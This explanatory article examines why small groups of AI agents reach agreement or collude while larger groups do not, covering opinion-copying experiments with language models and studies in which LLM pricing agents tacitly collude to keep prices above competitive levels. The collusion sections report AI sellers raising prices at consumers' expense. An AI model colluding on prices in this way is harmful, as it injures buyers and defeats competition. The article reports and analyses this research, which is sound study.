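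Suppose five agents have all settled on option A, and nobody uses option B. They choose one at a time, with five choices to a round. On each choice, an agent reinvents B with probability 0.001, and otherwise copies a random member of the group. The chance of at least one reinvention in a round is

1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.5%

so the average wait is about 200 rounds. In an experiment of 100 rounds, B would never reappear in 61% of runs, and a researcher could easily conclude that it was extinct. In an experiment of 1,000 rounds, it would fail to reappear in fewer than 1%.

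Most reinventions of B die out, because a single user of B, like a lone dissenter among the ants, converts the whole group with probability 1/N, here 1/5. The group therefore takes about five reinventions, or 1,000 rounds, to switch to B. Ten agents would take about as long, since they reinvent B twice as often but each attempt is half as likely to succeed. Fan and colleagues quote a general approximation for when unprompted switching is rare, in which the average time is 1/ε plus a small correction that hardly depends on group size. This approximation fails in larger groups. Saito and Kaneko (2014), in *Theoretical Analysis of Discreteness-Induced Transition in Autocatalytic Reaction Dynamics*, calculated the times exactly and found that they rise steeply above the critical size. They also note that the model is almost the same as a standard one in genetics, in which a lost gene variant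 returns only by mutation.

If an extinct A is just as likely to be reinvented, the mean-field prediction is that 9% of agents will be using B after 100 rounds, or a little under half an agent in a group of five. But in about nine groups in ten, no agent would be using B, and in most of the others, all the agents would have switched to it.

Whether zero is a trap depends on the probability of reinvention and the number of agents:

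- If the five agents reinvented B with probability 0.1, it would reappear in 41% of rounds, so zero would not be much of a trap. With a probability of one in a million, the average wait would be 200,000 rounds.
- At one in a thousand, 50 agents would wait about 20 rounds on average, and 1,000 agents would reinvent B in 63% of rounds.

The critical size in this example is about 1,000 agents, and the continuous equation gives the same figure, so the loss of the two peaks in larger groups is noise-induced. The probability of reinvention is the same quantity as ε in the ant model, so measuring it answers both questions that the explanations raise. If it is exactly zero, there is no critical size, because copying alone eventually makes every finite group unanimous, though larger groups take longer.

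Whole numbers matter more when agents respond to a fixed threshold. In the example where sellers lock in a high price once three quarters of them choose it, the chance of locking it in rises from 6% with seven sellers to 14% with eight. If the number of high prices is replaced with a continuous quantity that has the same average and spread, the chance falls from 9% to 8%. The general decline as sellers are added remains after this change, so it comes from noise, but the jump at the eighth seller disappears, so it comes from whole numbers.

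Unlike molecules, agents can remember an option after everyone has stopped using it. The pricing agents of Keppo and colleagues saw up to a hundred past rounds, so they could return to an abandoned price within that time without reinventing it. A researcher testing whether an option is lost for good once no agent uses it would therefore have to measure reinvention after the option has left every agent's memory.

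Ruling out a small chance that an agent will reinvent B takes many trials. If an agent made 3,000 choices without reinventing B, that would only just rule out a probability of one in a thousand per choice at the usual 95% confidence level. Sampling settings also matter. Some software discards low-scoring candidates before drawing one. If it always discards B, the probability of choosing B is exactly zero, however many rounds are run.

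## The view that critical size depends on how each agent reads the group

In the ant model, group size matters only because it changes the amount of random variation. But a language-model agent that reads 200 opinions before choosing may respond differently from one that reads 20, even if the share favouring each option is the same in both cases.

Research on this possibility began with the opinion experiments of De Marzo and colleagues, first posted in 2024 and revised in April 2025. Half of each group started with the opinion "k" and half with "z", two letters chosen to be meaningless. At every step, one randomly chosen agent received a list of all the other agents' opinions, each under a random name such as "X7v". The prompt called these agents its friends and asked which opinion it wanted to support, without asking it to agree with anyone. The agent had no memory, and the list left out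 its own opinion. Because models often prefer one label to another, the researchers kept swapping the two letters at random.

The experiment included twenty runs of 50 agents for each model. Every Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo group became unanimous within about ten choices per agent. Some Llama 3 70B groups did too, but no GPT-3.5 Turbo or Claude 3 Haiku group did.

### The majority force

To explain these differences, De Marzo and colleagues measured each model's response curve. Let m be the lead of one opinion, meaning the share of agents that hold it minus the share that hold the other. A 60–40 split gives m = 0.2, and unanimity gives m = 1 or m = −1. The probability that an agent picks the first opinion was close to

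P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1 and is steepest at zero. The majority force, β, sets how steep the curve is. If 60% of the group holds an opinion, an agent picks it 55% of the time when β is 0.5, 60% when β is 1, and 77% when β is 3. The curve fitted nine of the ten models well. The exception, GPT-3.5 Turbo, had no measurable majority force.

The average lead among new choices is 2P(m) − 1, which equals tanh(βm). A group's lead therefore stays constant, on average, when

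m = tanh(βm)

An even split, m = 0, always satisfies this equation. When β is below 1, it is the only solution, because a small lead shrinks with each round of new choices. When β is above 1, a small lead grows until the group reaches one of two other solutions, one for each opinion. The majority is then 83% of the group for β = 1.2, 93% for β = 1.5 and 98% for β = 2. Physicists use the same equation for magnets, whose atoms tend to line up.

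The ants' behaviour corresponds to a majority force just below 1, so their two lopsided states depend on noise. Mean-field theory predicts two such states when the majority force is above 1.

### Full agreement needs a stronger force

A group can keep a large, stable majority without ever being unanimous. An agent that sees everyone else agree still picks the other option with probability 1 − P(1), which is about e^(−2β). A group of N agents therefore has about Ne^(−2β) dissenters at a time. This number is 1 when

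β = ½ log N

where log is the natural logarithm. De Marzo and colleagues reached this threshold by a different route, working out when ordinary fluctuations around the stable majority are large enough to carry the group to unanimity. If β is above the threshold, the time to full agreement grows slowly, in proportion to log N. If β is below it, the time grows exponentially with N, and in practice large groups never agree completely.

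The balance of steps up and down that solved the ant model also gives the exact long-run distribution here. The share of time that a group spends with n agents on one option is proportional to

[N!/(n!(N − n)!)] × e^(−2βn(N − n)/(N − 1))

With β fixed at 2, this gives:

| State of the group | N = 20 | N = 50 | N = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agents agree | 67% | 37% | 2% |
| At least 90% agree | 98% | 99.6% | over 99.9% |

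By the same formula, a group that favours one side spends Ne^(−2β) times as long with one dissenter as with none. For β = 2, unanimity stops being the most likely state at about 55 agents. Ants that departed from unanimity as often as these agents do would have almost the same critical size. In larger groups, however, the ants drift towards an even split, while about 98% of the agents stay on one side.

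Agreement has two possible critical sizes. At one, the group is no longer unanimous most of the time, and at the other it loses its majority altogether. If β is constant and above 1, the group can lose only its unanimity, and it does so gradually.

### The force weakens as the list grows

De Marzo and colleagues also measured β in groups of 10 agents upwards and found that, for every model they tested, it fell once groups were large enough. The threshold for full agreement, ½ log N, rises with group size, so the critical size is where the two meet. The revised paper puts it at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet still reached agreement in groups of 1,000, the largest the researchers tried.

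Other publications quote different numbers because the first version of the paper used β = 1 as the threshold, which gave about 50 agents for Llama 3 70B and 150 for GPT-4o. The two sets of estimates are compatible. At the revised critical sizes, β is still ½ log 30 = 1.7 for Llama 3 70B and ½ log 80 = 2.2 for GPT-4o, so both groups should keep a majority of more than 95%. A group of 40 Llama agents would rarely be unanimous but would still lean heavily one way, and the lean would disappear at about 50 agents.

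An agent in the experiment has no memory and cannot see its own opinion, so it cannot stick to a decision. A divided group therefore consists of agents that keep changing sides. A University of Konstanz press release on AlphaGalileo, *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, wrongly describes groups above the limit as splitting into two factions that each stick to their decision.

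None of this suggests that one extra copy would matter much. Going from 30 agents to 31 raises the threshold by less than 0.02. The change is also gradual in practice, since some groups of 50 Llama agents still reached full agreement even though the estimated limit was 30.

The critical sizes also depend on details of the experiment. De Marzo and colleagues tried five wordings of the prompt, and for Llama 3 70B two produced a very different response curve that tanh did not fit. The estimate of 30 may therefore hold only for some wordings. More capable models were less sensitive to wording and had a stronger majority force. In groups of 50, β correlated at 0.76 with scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and language understanding. Its correlation with the amount of text a model can read at once was weaker, at 0.49, and could have been due to chance.

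Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 made no substantial difference. Under the standard sampling rule, it would have divided β by five if a model's scores for the two letters depended only on the lead. Perhaps most of the randomness came from the lists, which had different names in a different order each time, rather than from the sampling. If so, lowering the temperature would do little to help a large group agree, contrary to the estimate based on the ant model.

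### Is the limit in reading or in counting?

Itkin repeated the measurements in July 2026 with six models and the original prompt to find out why a critical size exists. The argument starts from the equation m = tanh(βm), which does not include group size. If β stays above 1, a stable majority is therefore possible at every N. A group can lose its majority at some finite size only if β falls below 1 as the group grows.

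This argument is correct for majorities but not for unanimity. Itkin found that β for DeepSeek's chat model stayed at about 1.9 regardless of the list's length, and gave the model's critical size as infinite. At that value, a group of 1,000 would keep about 97% of its agents on one option, with around 27 dissenters. Unanimity would stop being the most likely state at about 45 agents.

The results for the six models were:

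| Model | β as the list grows | Size at which the majority is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | too high to measure | none |
| GLM-5.2 | too high to measure | none |
| DeepSeek-chat | constant, about 1.9 | none |
| GPT-4 Turbo | falls slowly | about 1,600 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | falls | about 1,600 |
| GPT-4o | falls | about 900 |

Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2, which are reasoning models that work through a problem in text before answering, followed even slight majorities without error. GPT-4o always followed a 75–25 majority, however long the list was, but it followed slight majorities less reliably in larger groups. That unreliability is enough to prevent agreement, because a group that starts evenly split has to build on a slight majority first.

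Itkin then added one sentence to GPT-4o's prompt, giving the number of agents on each side. With this change, β no longer declined and the critical size disappeared. Itkin concluded that the limit comes from turning a long list into a count, and has nothing to do with how the group's opinions evolve.

Itkin acknowledges that the extra sentence also made the prompt longer and may have drawn attention to the majority, so it may have helped for reasons other than saving the model the work of counting. Two other results suggest that counting was not the main difficulty. When Itkin asked GPT-4o only which opinion was more common, its accuracy did not decline as the list grew longer. De Marzo and colleagues had run a similar test using lists in which between 40% and 60% of the letters were the same. GPT-4o named the more common letter 83% of the time with 51 letters and 76% with 501. GPT-3.5 Turbo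 did about as well, at 84% and 80%, even though it had no measurable majority force as an agent.

These models could estimate the majority in a long list when a prompt asked for it, but in larger groups they were less likely to use it when choosing an opinion. Stating the count may have worked because it made the majority relevant to the choice.

The critical sizes are uncertain. With the same threshold, Itkin's estimate for GPT-4o is about six times the 150 that De Marzo and colleagues first reported. Itkin's estimate for Llama is about 30 times theirs, although Itkin used Llama 3.3 and they used Llama 3. Itkin does not claim to match their values and notes that the method overestimates β in small groups. The stronger finding is that β declines in some models but not in others.

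*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), a later paper by the original authors and two others, supports this. It is mainly about groups that become stuck in a harmful consensus, but it also reports β for Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5 mini in groups of 20 to 500 agents, using three pairs of opinions. This time β stayed the same or rose slightly as groups grew. The models' own preference for one of the opinions tended to weaken, perhaps because a longer list takes up more of the prompt. Larger groups of these models would therefore be more likely to follow whichever opinion was ahead rather than the one each agent preferred.

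### The same share can mean different things

The majority-force equation assumes that, at a given group size, only the share of agents on each side matters. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, tested whether the number of agents on each side also matters. Their agents decided whether to share a political post after reading that, for example, 2 of the 10 accounts they followed had supported it. The researchers asked Mistral 7B, an open-weight model, this question 200 times for each combination of numbers, for up to 155 accounts and four posts.

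When 2 of 10 accounts had shared a post, an agent shared it at most 1% of the time. When 20 of 100 had, it did so between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. An agent became more likely than not to share once about 6 of 20 accounts had done so, or 9 to 15 of 50, or 12 to 18 of 152. The number needed therefore rose as the group grew from 20 to 152 accounts, but less than in proportion to the group's size.

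This effect differs from the weakening of majority-following in larger groups, although Baumann and Starnini describe the two findings as agreeing. A lower β flattens the response curve, so agents are less sensitive to which side is ahead. Here the midpoint of the curve moved, so agents with more contacts needed a smaller share of them to act. Counting errors cannot explain the shift, since the prompt stated both numbers. Giving agents an explicit count may therefore remove one effect of group size but leave this shift in place.

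A response curve measured at one size can therefore give badly wrong predictions at another. The researchers built networks of 1,000 agents with different numbers of contacts and gave every agent the curve measured with 155 contacts. They wrongly predicted that posts would take over every network from the smallest number of initial sharers when they applied the curve to the share of contacts, and that posts would hardly spread at all when they applied it to the number of contacts. When they used the curve measured for each agent's actual number of contacts, they closely predicted the results of the full simulations, including how many initial sharers a post needed to take off.

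A curve averaged over all numbers of contacts predicted too little spreading for a post supporting gun rights and too much for the other three posts. Agents with three contacts shared the gun-rights post 82% of the time after just one contact had shared it, compared with at most 23% for the other posts. In a sparse network, the gun-rights post spread from about 2% of agents to 73%. The averaged curve did not predict this because it underestimated how often agents with few contacts would share the post.

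This evidence comes from one small model with one prompt, and agents could not take back a decision to share, so the experiment does not show whether a group would have two stable states. It does show why measuring a single copy's response to a large group is not enough to predict how a small group will behave.

The number of messages an agent reads can also have a critical value when group size stays the same. In *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding*, Fukushima (2026) studied groups of 32 agents that judged factual claims and read only some of one another's messages. Each message counted for less as an agent received more of them. From measurements of single agents, Fukushima predicted that groups of Llama 3.1 8B agents could not settle on a wrong answer if each agent read, on average, fewer than 6.4 of the 31 possible messages. The prediction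 failed in 1,414 test runs, and the correct side won less than half the time.

The cause was the wording of the claims, which pushed agents towards one answer before they had read any messages. After Fukushima measured this push for each claim, the same message weights reproduced the results. With a second model, the group's behaviour changed at the predicted points. A group of fixed size can therefore have a critical number of messages, but that number may differ between questions.

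### Separating reading from randomness

If β falls below 1 as a group grows, the two lopsided states disappear, and this doesn't depend on randomness or on agents coming in whole numbers. An equation for the average predicts the change correctly if it uses the β measured at each group size. The threshold for keeping a majority comes from the agents' response curve, though randomness still determines which option wins from an even start and whether the group becomes unanimous.

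Noise and the way each agent reads the group could both explain why small groups of AI agents agree and large ones do not, so observing that pattern doesn't support one explanation over the other. Testing a single agent can help to separate them. A researcher would show the agent lists of different lengths with the same share on each side. If its responses changed with the length of the list, the way it reads the group would be at least part of the cause. If they stayed the same and the majority force was slightly below 1, any critical size would have to come from noise.

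Another test would keep the group large but shorten the list each agent reads. Suppose that β is 3 for a list of 20 agents and below 1 for a list of 1,000. A group of 1,000 in which everyone reads the full list would stay divided. If each agent instead saw 20 others chosen at random, sampling variation would reduce the effective β to a little over 2, which is still enough for a stable majority. Noise in the average of 1,000 agents would be small in both cases, so if the shorter list restored agreement, the obstacle must have been how the agents read the long list.

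The two explanations also differ in how easily a critical size can change. Under the noise explanation, it depends on how often an agent departs from the group, whereas under the reading explanation, one added sentence or a newer model can remove it. A regulator then could not rely on a limit of 80 agents measured for GPT-4o, because an operator could remove that threshold by showing the agents a running count.

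It is less clear how far these results apply to prices. *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) reports De Marzo's view that adding goals or rewards should make coordination easier. That may not hold for sellers, who can gain by undercutting one another.

How each copy read the group could still have contributed to the result that Keppo and colleagues found with a fifth seller. Five current prices are a short list, but adding the fifth copy also lengthened the price history in each prompt from up to 400 past prices to up to 500. Replacing this history with a short summary would test this explanation. If five copies then settled on a high price, the long history had probably helped prevent them from doing so before. If they still did not, the temptation to undercut would be a more likely cause.

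## Why the number of sellers matters for collusion

Sellers who all charge a high price earn more as a group, but any one of them can usually earn more for a while by undercutting the rest. In economic models of tacit collusion, a seller keeps its price high if the extra profit from undercutting is smaller than the profit it would lose later, once its rivals cut their prices too. Adding sellers changes how these two amounts compare, even if every seller reads the market perfectly and never acts at random.

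The simplest case is a market for identical goods. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) calls demand in this market all-or-nothing because the cheapest seller gets every customer. Sellers who tie for the lowest price share the customers equally. If all sellers have the same costs, the competitive price equals cost, so nobody makes a profit at that price.

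Suppose that n such sellers all charge the same high price and together earn a profit of Π per round. If any seller undercuts that price, they all charge the competitive price from then on. The strength of this threat depends on the discount factor, δ, the value a seller places today on one unit of profit in the next round. At δ = 0.95, a dollar of profit is worth 95 cents today if it arrives next round and about 90 cents if it arrives the round after.

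For one seller, staying at the high price is worth

Π/n × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = Π/(n(1 − δ))

A seller that undercuts by a tiny amount earns almost all of Π once and nothing afterwards. Staying is at least as good as undercutting if Π/(n(1 − δ)) ≥ Π, which simplifies to

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

With a discount factor δ of 0.95, this condition holds for up to 20 sellers. Twenty-one sellers would need a δ of at least 0.952. The limit is 10 sellers if δ is 0.9, and 100 if it is 0.99.

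This whole-number threshold arises without noise, and it is abrupt. Π cancels out of the condition, so adding the twenty-first seller rules out every shared price above cost. In the ant model, by contrast, colonies just below and just above the critical size behave almost identically.

Sellers may also fail to notice some price cuts, for example because a copy misreads a long list of prices. Keppo and colleagues give a version of the condition in which rivals detect an undercut with probability ρ. For n sellers of identical goods, it becomes

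δ ≥ (n − 1)/(n − 1 + ρ)

If rivals detect only half of all undercuts, the limit at δ = 0.95 falls from 20 sellers to 10. Poor detection can therefore lower the critical number even when incentives create it.

Sellers that meet the condition can sustain a high price, but they won't necessarily do so. Twenty patient sellers could also charge the competitive price forever, because none would gain by raising its price alone. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) makes this point and reports both outcomes when language models priced identical goods. Agents that chose a price every round, after reading the full history of their own and their rivals' prices, could hold prices well above cost. Agents that read summaries of their own past profits, and revised their pricing only every 25 rounds, drifted towards the competitive price. So a test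 that replaces the long price history with a summary would need to include rivals' prices in the summary, or it might remove the information that the copies need to collude.

### When the goods are not identical

Most experiments with AI sellers, including the one by Keppo and colleagues, use a gentler kind of demand called logit demand. A cheaper seller attracts more customers, but others keep some of theirs, and a few people buy nothing. In the usual version, the share of customers who buy from seller i at price pᵢ is

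e^((2 − pᵢ)/0.25) / (1 + the sum of e^((2 − pⱼ)/0.25) over all sellers)

and each unit costs 1 to supply. This has the same form as the sampling rule for language models, with 0.25 in place of the temperature.

The limit of 20 sellers does not apply here. Undercutting wins only some of the rivals' customers, and sellers still make a profit at the competitive price, which makes the punishment milder. The discount factor needed to hold a price is now

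(profit from undercutting − profit at the shared price) / (profit from undercutting − profit at the competitive price)

The monopoly price is the one that maximises the sellers' joint profit. If they share that price and a seller considers its best possible undercut, the demand formula gives these profits per seller and round:

| Sellers | At the monopoly price | From the best undercut | At the competitive price | δ needed | δ needed for identical goods |
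|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.338 | 0.412 | 0.223 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.250 | 0.374 | 0.120 | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.201 | 0.355 | 0.082 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.169 | 0.343 | 0.062 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 0.056 | 0.294 | 0.013 | 0.85 | 0.95 |

The temptation to undercut grows quickly with the number of sellers. The best undercut raises a seller's profit by 22% when there are two sellers and doubles it when there are five. Undercutting also hurts rivals more when there are more sellers. In a four-seller example from *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026), one seller drops its price to 1.50 while the others stay at the monopoly price of 2.05. Its profit rises from 0.20 to 0.34, and each rival's falls to 0.08, about what it would earn at the competitive price.

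With δ = 0.95, about 90 sellers could hold the full monopoly price, and a larger group could hold a lower one. If the sellers halve the gap between their shared price and the competitive price, the profit lost to punishment roughly halves, but the gain from undercutting falls to about a quarter. Some price above the competitive level therefore always satisfies the condition, however many sellers there are, provided they care about the future at all. As the group grows past 90, the highest price it can hold falls gradually, whereas sellers of identical goods cannot collude at all above a threshold number.

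The patience condition can't explain why five copies didn't settle. Keppo and colleagues told their agents to use a discount factor of 0.95, and five sellers need only 0.62 to hold the monopoly price. Undercutting would have gained a seller 0.17 once and cost it 0.11 in every later round, and at a discount factor of 0.95 those later losses have a present value of about 2. The five copies therefore had good reason to keep a high price if they could find one. The theory still gives the right direction, since undercutting becomes more tempting with every added seller.

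### People and earlier pricing programs

The human evidence points the same way. The groups of four or five in which Huck and colleagues found no collusion typically produced at least the competitive quantity. The size of the effect is less certain. The experiments reviewed in *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* suggest a more gradual change than the title *Two are Few and Four are Many* implies. In one experiment, output became more collusive when the number of firms fell from six to four, and again when it fell from four to two. In another, pairs colluded more often than trios, but the difference was not statistically significant among the participants who were managers.

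Stopping experiments early does not explain why groups of four people compete. Earlier research had found that markets which looked very competitive for the first 25 to 50 rounds slowly became more collusive over 1,200 rounds. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth repeated the experiment and got the same result with two firms. With four firms, no market became permanently collusive, and average output stayed above the competitive quantity.

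Before language models, most research on pricing software used Q-learning. A Q-learning program keeps a table of the estimated long-run profit from each price in each situation, and revises one entry after each round. In simulations, these programs colluded less as the number of sellers rose, but still colluded substantially in groups of three and four. They also learned slowly, taking around a million rounds to settle.

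*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) used a newer kind of learning program that estimates profits with neural networks, so trying one price also teaches it about nearby prices. This cut the learning time to about 50,000 rounds. The paper measured collusion by profit gain, which is 0% if sellers earn the competitive profit and 100% if they earn the monopoly profit, with both benchmarks recalculated for each number of sellers. The average gain was about 30% with two sellers and 25% with three.

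High profits alone do not prove that sellers punish undercutting, because a program might charge a high price whatever its rivals do. Frick therefore stopped the learning, forced one seller to undercut for a single round, and checked whether this was profitable. Undercutting was unprofitable in 36% of tests with two sellers and 30% with three. The margin of error puts the two-seller figure between 30% and 43%, so the difference could be due to chance. With four sellers, collusion still developed, but more slowly. Profit gains were lower still, and the programs needed about 100,000 rounds before punishment made undercutting unprofitable in a sizeable share of cases.

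### From two to five copies of one model

Keppo and colleagues varied the number of copies more widely than anyone else studying language models in this market. Each seller used its own copy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open-weight reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. Each copy's task was to maximise its discounted profit, and its prompt included the number of sellers, the cost per unit and the discount factor, but not the demand formula. Each copy also saw past prices, its own past sales and the pricing plan it had written in the previous round.

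The researchers did ten runs for each number of sellers. Each run lasted until prices settled or 1,000 rounds had passed. As a check, they told pairs of copies to care only about the current round. These pairs settled at 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, so the copies responded to patience as the theory predicts.

With patient copies, the results were:

| Copies | Average price | Average rounds to settle | Rise over 1.47 | Rise over the competitive price for that many sellers | Profit gain at that price |
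|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 195 | 22% | 22% | 91% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 208 | 36% | 46% | 100% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 542 | 11% | 23% | 57% |
| 5 | 1.51 | did not settle | 3% | 15% | 36% |

The fourth column gives the published figures, which understate collusion in the larger groups. Keppo and colleagues compared every price with 1.47, but the competitive price falls as sellers join the market. It is 1.37 for three sellers, 1.33 for four and 1.31 for five. The last two columns correct for this, using the average prices and the demand formula.

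The correction changes the result that first suggested a critical size. Prices now fall from 23% to 15% above the competitive level, instead of from 11% to 3%, so collusion appears to weaken rather than end. Even 15% is probably too low, because the figure of 1.51 comes from the lowest of the five prices at the end of each run, not their average.

The copies' written explanations changed as the group grew. With three copies, one wrote that "maintaining the price at $2.00 is optimal". With five, several wrote about the risk of being undercut or starting a price war. These explanations fit the economists' view, but Keppo and colleagues acknowledge that they may not show how the model chose its prices. In a run with four copies, prices kept moving between 1.55 and 1.65 even after they had settled by the researchers' definition.

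### Does the fifth copy cause a jump?

The largest change came with the fourth copy. Between three and four copies, the average price fell by 0.37 and the time to settle rose by a factor of 2.6. Between four and five, the price fell by only about 0.12. The fifth copy looks special because no group of five settled.

The 1,000-round cap could explain that. If the fifth copy had slowed the group by the same factor as the fourth, five copies would have needed about 1,400 rounds on average. But results from human groups of four suggest that extra time does not always help.

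The definition of settling also becomes stricter as the group grows, because a stray price from any copy restarts the count of a hundred rounds. Suppose every copy aims for the same high price but has a 0.01 probability of straying from it in each round, independently of the others. Two copies would take about 325 rounds on average to complete a hundred consecutive rounds without a stray price. Three would take about 650, four about 1,390 and five about 3,090. Around three quarters of the groups of five would reach the cap without settling, even though their copies were as collusive as those in the pairs. These times don't match the measured ones, but they show that a constant error rate per copy can produce a steep rise in settling time.

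Mistakes could also end a high price altogether. Suppose now that each seller cuts its price by mistake with probability 0.01 per round, and that a single mistake ends the high price for everyone. The high price survives a round with probability 0.99ⁿ, so it lasts on average

1/(1 − 0.99ⁿ)

rounds. That is about 50 rounds for two sellers, 34 for three, 25 for four and 20 for five. If the sellers then took 20 rounds to restore the high price, they would be charging it 72% of the time with two sellers, 63% with three, 56% with four and 51% with five. Collusion declines at every step, and no step stands out.

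Mistakes also weaken the reason for cooperating, because a seller has less to lose from undercutting if the high price will probably collapse soon anyway. For identical goods and punishment that lasts for ever, the condition becomes roughly

δ × 0.99ⁿ ≥ 1 − 1/n

At δ = 0.95, a 1% chance of a mistake lowers the limit from 20 sellers to 8. A model that makes fewer mistakes could therefore collude in larger groups. The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent. If copies tended to make the same mistake in the same round, they would interrupt the high price less often.

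Neither of these models explains why three copies charged more than two. Part of the reason is that the monopoly price rises from 1.92 to 2.00 when a third seller joins, because the new product attracts people who would otherwise have bought nothing. This accounts for 0.08 of the 0.20 increase. The rest may be related to 2.00 being a round number, which several copies could easily arrive at separately. Chance is an unlikely explanation because the average price varied very little between the ten runs.

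Four group sizes are too few to tell a steep slope from a jump, and this part of the experiment used only one model. Keppo and colleagues repeated some of their other tests with GPT-5-mini, but only with pairs of sellers. Pairs of patient copies charged 2.31 on average, well above the monopoly price, so the pattern from two to five sellers might be quite different for that model.

### Newer models do not share one critical number

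Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, compared two and three sellers using several newer models and the same demand formula. Each run lasted 300 rounds, and the sellers in a market all used the same model. For the three proprietary models, profit gains fell sharply when a third copy joined. The table puts these results beside the others in this market:

| Pricing agent | Study | 2 sellers | 3 sellers | 4 sellers | 5 sellers |
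|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Keppo and colleagues | 91% | 100% | 57% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Lee and Park | 98% | 36% | – | – |
| GPT-5 | Lee and Park | 56% | 27% | – | – |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Lee and Park | 37% | 19% | – | – |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Lee | – | – | 79% | – |
| Neural-network learner | Frick | 30% | 25% | lower | – |

The direction is the same for all three of Lee and Park's proprietary models, but the estimates are rough. They come from six runs per model with three sellers, split between two prompts. Under one prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5's profit gain had a standard deviation of 69 percentage points, larger than its average of 41%. The researchers also averaged profits over whole runs, so a market that started competitively and later became collusive would get an intermediate score.

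Most of the smaller open models in the study earned less than the competitive profit with both two and three sellers, so there was no collusion for a third seller to weaken. For several of these models, adding the third seller raised profits toward the competitive level.

The largest drop in profit came at different numbers of copies for different models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost most of its profit gain when a third copy was added, while the DeepSeek model reached the full monopoly profit with three copies and fell back when a fourth was added. These results count against a general critical number for language models, which should put the largest drop at about the same place for each model.

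The two results for Claude Haiku 4.5 are harder to reconcile with any fixed number. Three copies had a profit gain of 19% in Lee and Park's market, while four copies had a gain of 79% in Lee's market, where undercutting is more tempting. One possible reason is the agents' memory. Lee's agents saw a table of the last 20 rounds, plus a short plan and a lesson they had written for themselves. Lee and Park's agents saw only the previous round's prices and their own cumulative profit, which makes it harder to notice that a high price has been stable. The studies also differed in their prompts, temperature and length, so this comparison cannot isolate the cause, but it does show that the set-up can matter more than one additional seller.

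Lee did not vary the number of sellers, but found that the results for four copies differed greatly between models. Each market ran for 200 rounds, with 20 runs per model, and Lee used the cheapest model from each of four providers. Four copies of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had a profit gain of 72%, and four copies of a DeepSeek model had 24%. Four copies of GPT-5 nano had none because their prices drifted above the monopoly level, where too many customers stopped buying. "Four are many" is therefore false for at least two current models in this market.

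Collusion does not always require every seller to take part. In the larger markets of *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, where firms chose quantities, GPT-4 kept average prices 12% to 32% above the competitive level even though the smallest firm did not take part. The bigger firms held back production, which raised the price, while the smallest produced more than its competitive quantity and earned over twice its competitive profit. In the theory for identical goods, one firm that didn't take part would have ended the high price for everyone. Here, all the firms earned at least their competitive profits, so the bigger ones had some reason to tolerate the smallest firm's extra production.

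A new seller can also disrupt collusion without being another copy. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) took a market with two copies of DeepSeek-V3.1 and added a third seller that set its prices at random. The two copies' prices fell below the competitive benchmark, which Garra had recalculated for three sellers. The number of sellers and their behaviour can therefore change prices even when the number of copies stays the same.

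### The danger of losing a seller

In the economists' view, adding copies weakens collusion as long as each new copy works for a separate seller, so the concern is losing a seller. In the experiment by Keppo and colleagues, prices were 23% higher with three copies than with four. The competitive price differs by only 3% between these two market sizes, so most of the gap came from stronger collusion and not from the ordinary effect of having one fewer competitor.

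A merger can reduce the number of sellers without changing the number of copies. If two of four shops merge and the new owner tells both pricing agents to maximise their joint profit, the market still has four copies but only three independent sellers. A regulator who counted copies would miss this change, even though incentives would have moved towards those of a market with three sellers.

It is less certain that prices would rise soon after such a merger. Keppo and colleagues kept the number of sellers fixed within each run, so their groups of three had never competed with a fourth. Copies that had spent hundreds of rounds at lower prices would still have those prices in their histories and plans, and might keep charging them for some time after a rival left. Removing a seller halfway through a run would test this.

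## The view that identical copies do not count as separate individuals

A merger can leave a market with four copies but only three independent sellers. Copies can also count as fewer individuals without any change of ownership, if chance affects them all in the same way. The small-number theory assumes that chance affects each individual independently. In the ant model, this is true of the ants at any given moment, and the calculation of how mistakes end a high price treated sellers the same way. Random variation averages out in a large group because one agent's high draw tends to offset another's low one. Copies of one model have the same weights and often read much the same text, so their choices may not offset each other.

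### Bias, shared inputs and separate draws

Suppose that a model picks a high price with probability 0.9 when demand is strong and 0.1 when demand is weak. Strong and weak demand are equally common. A thousand copies read the same demand report each round, and the software makes a separate random draw for each copy.

While demand stays strong, about 900 copies choose the high price, give or take 9 or 10, which is the spread expected from a thousand independent agents. The copies' shared bias towards the high price shifts the average without adding noise. A mean-field prediction accounts for this bias as long as it uses the right response curve.

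If demand instead changes at random from round to round, the number choosing the high price jumps between about 900 and about 100, and adding copies does not smooth out the jumps. Over many rounds, the choices of any two copies have a correlation of 0.64, on a scale where 0 means no tendency to move together and 1 means that they always do. The draws within each round are still independent, so the correlation comes entirely from the changing demand, which is the same for all copies.

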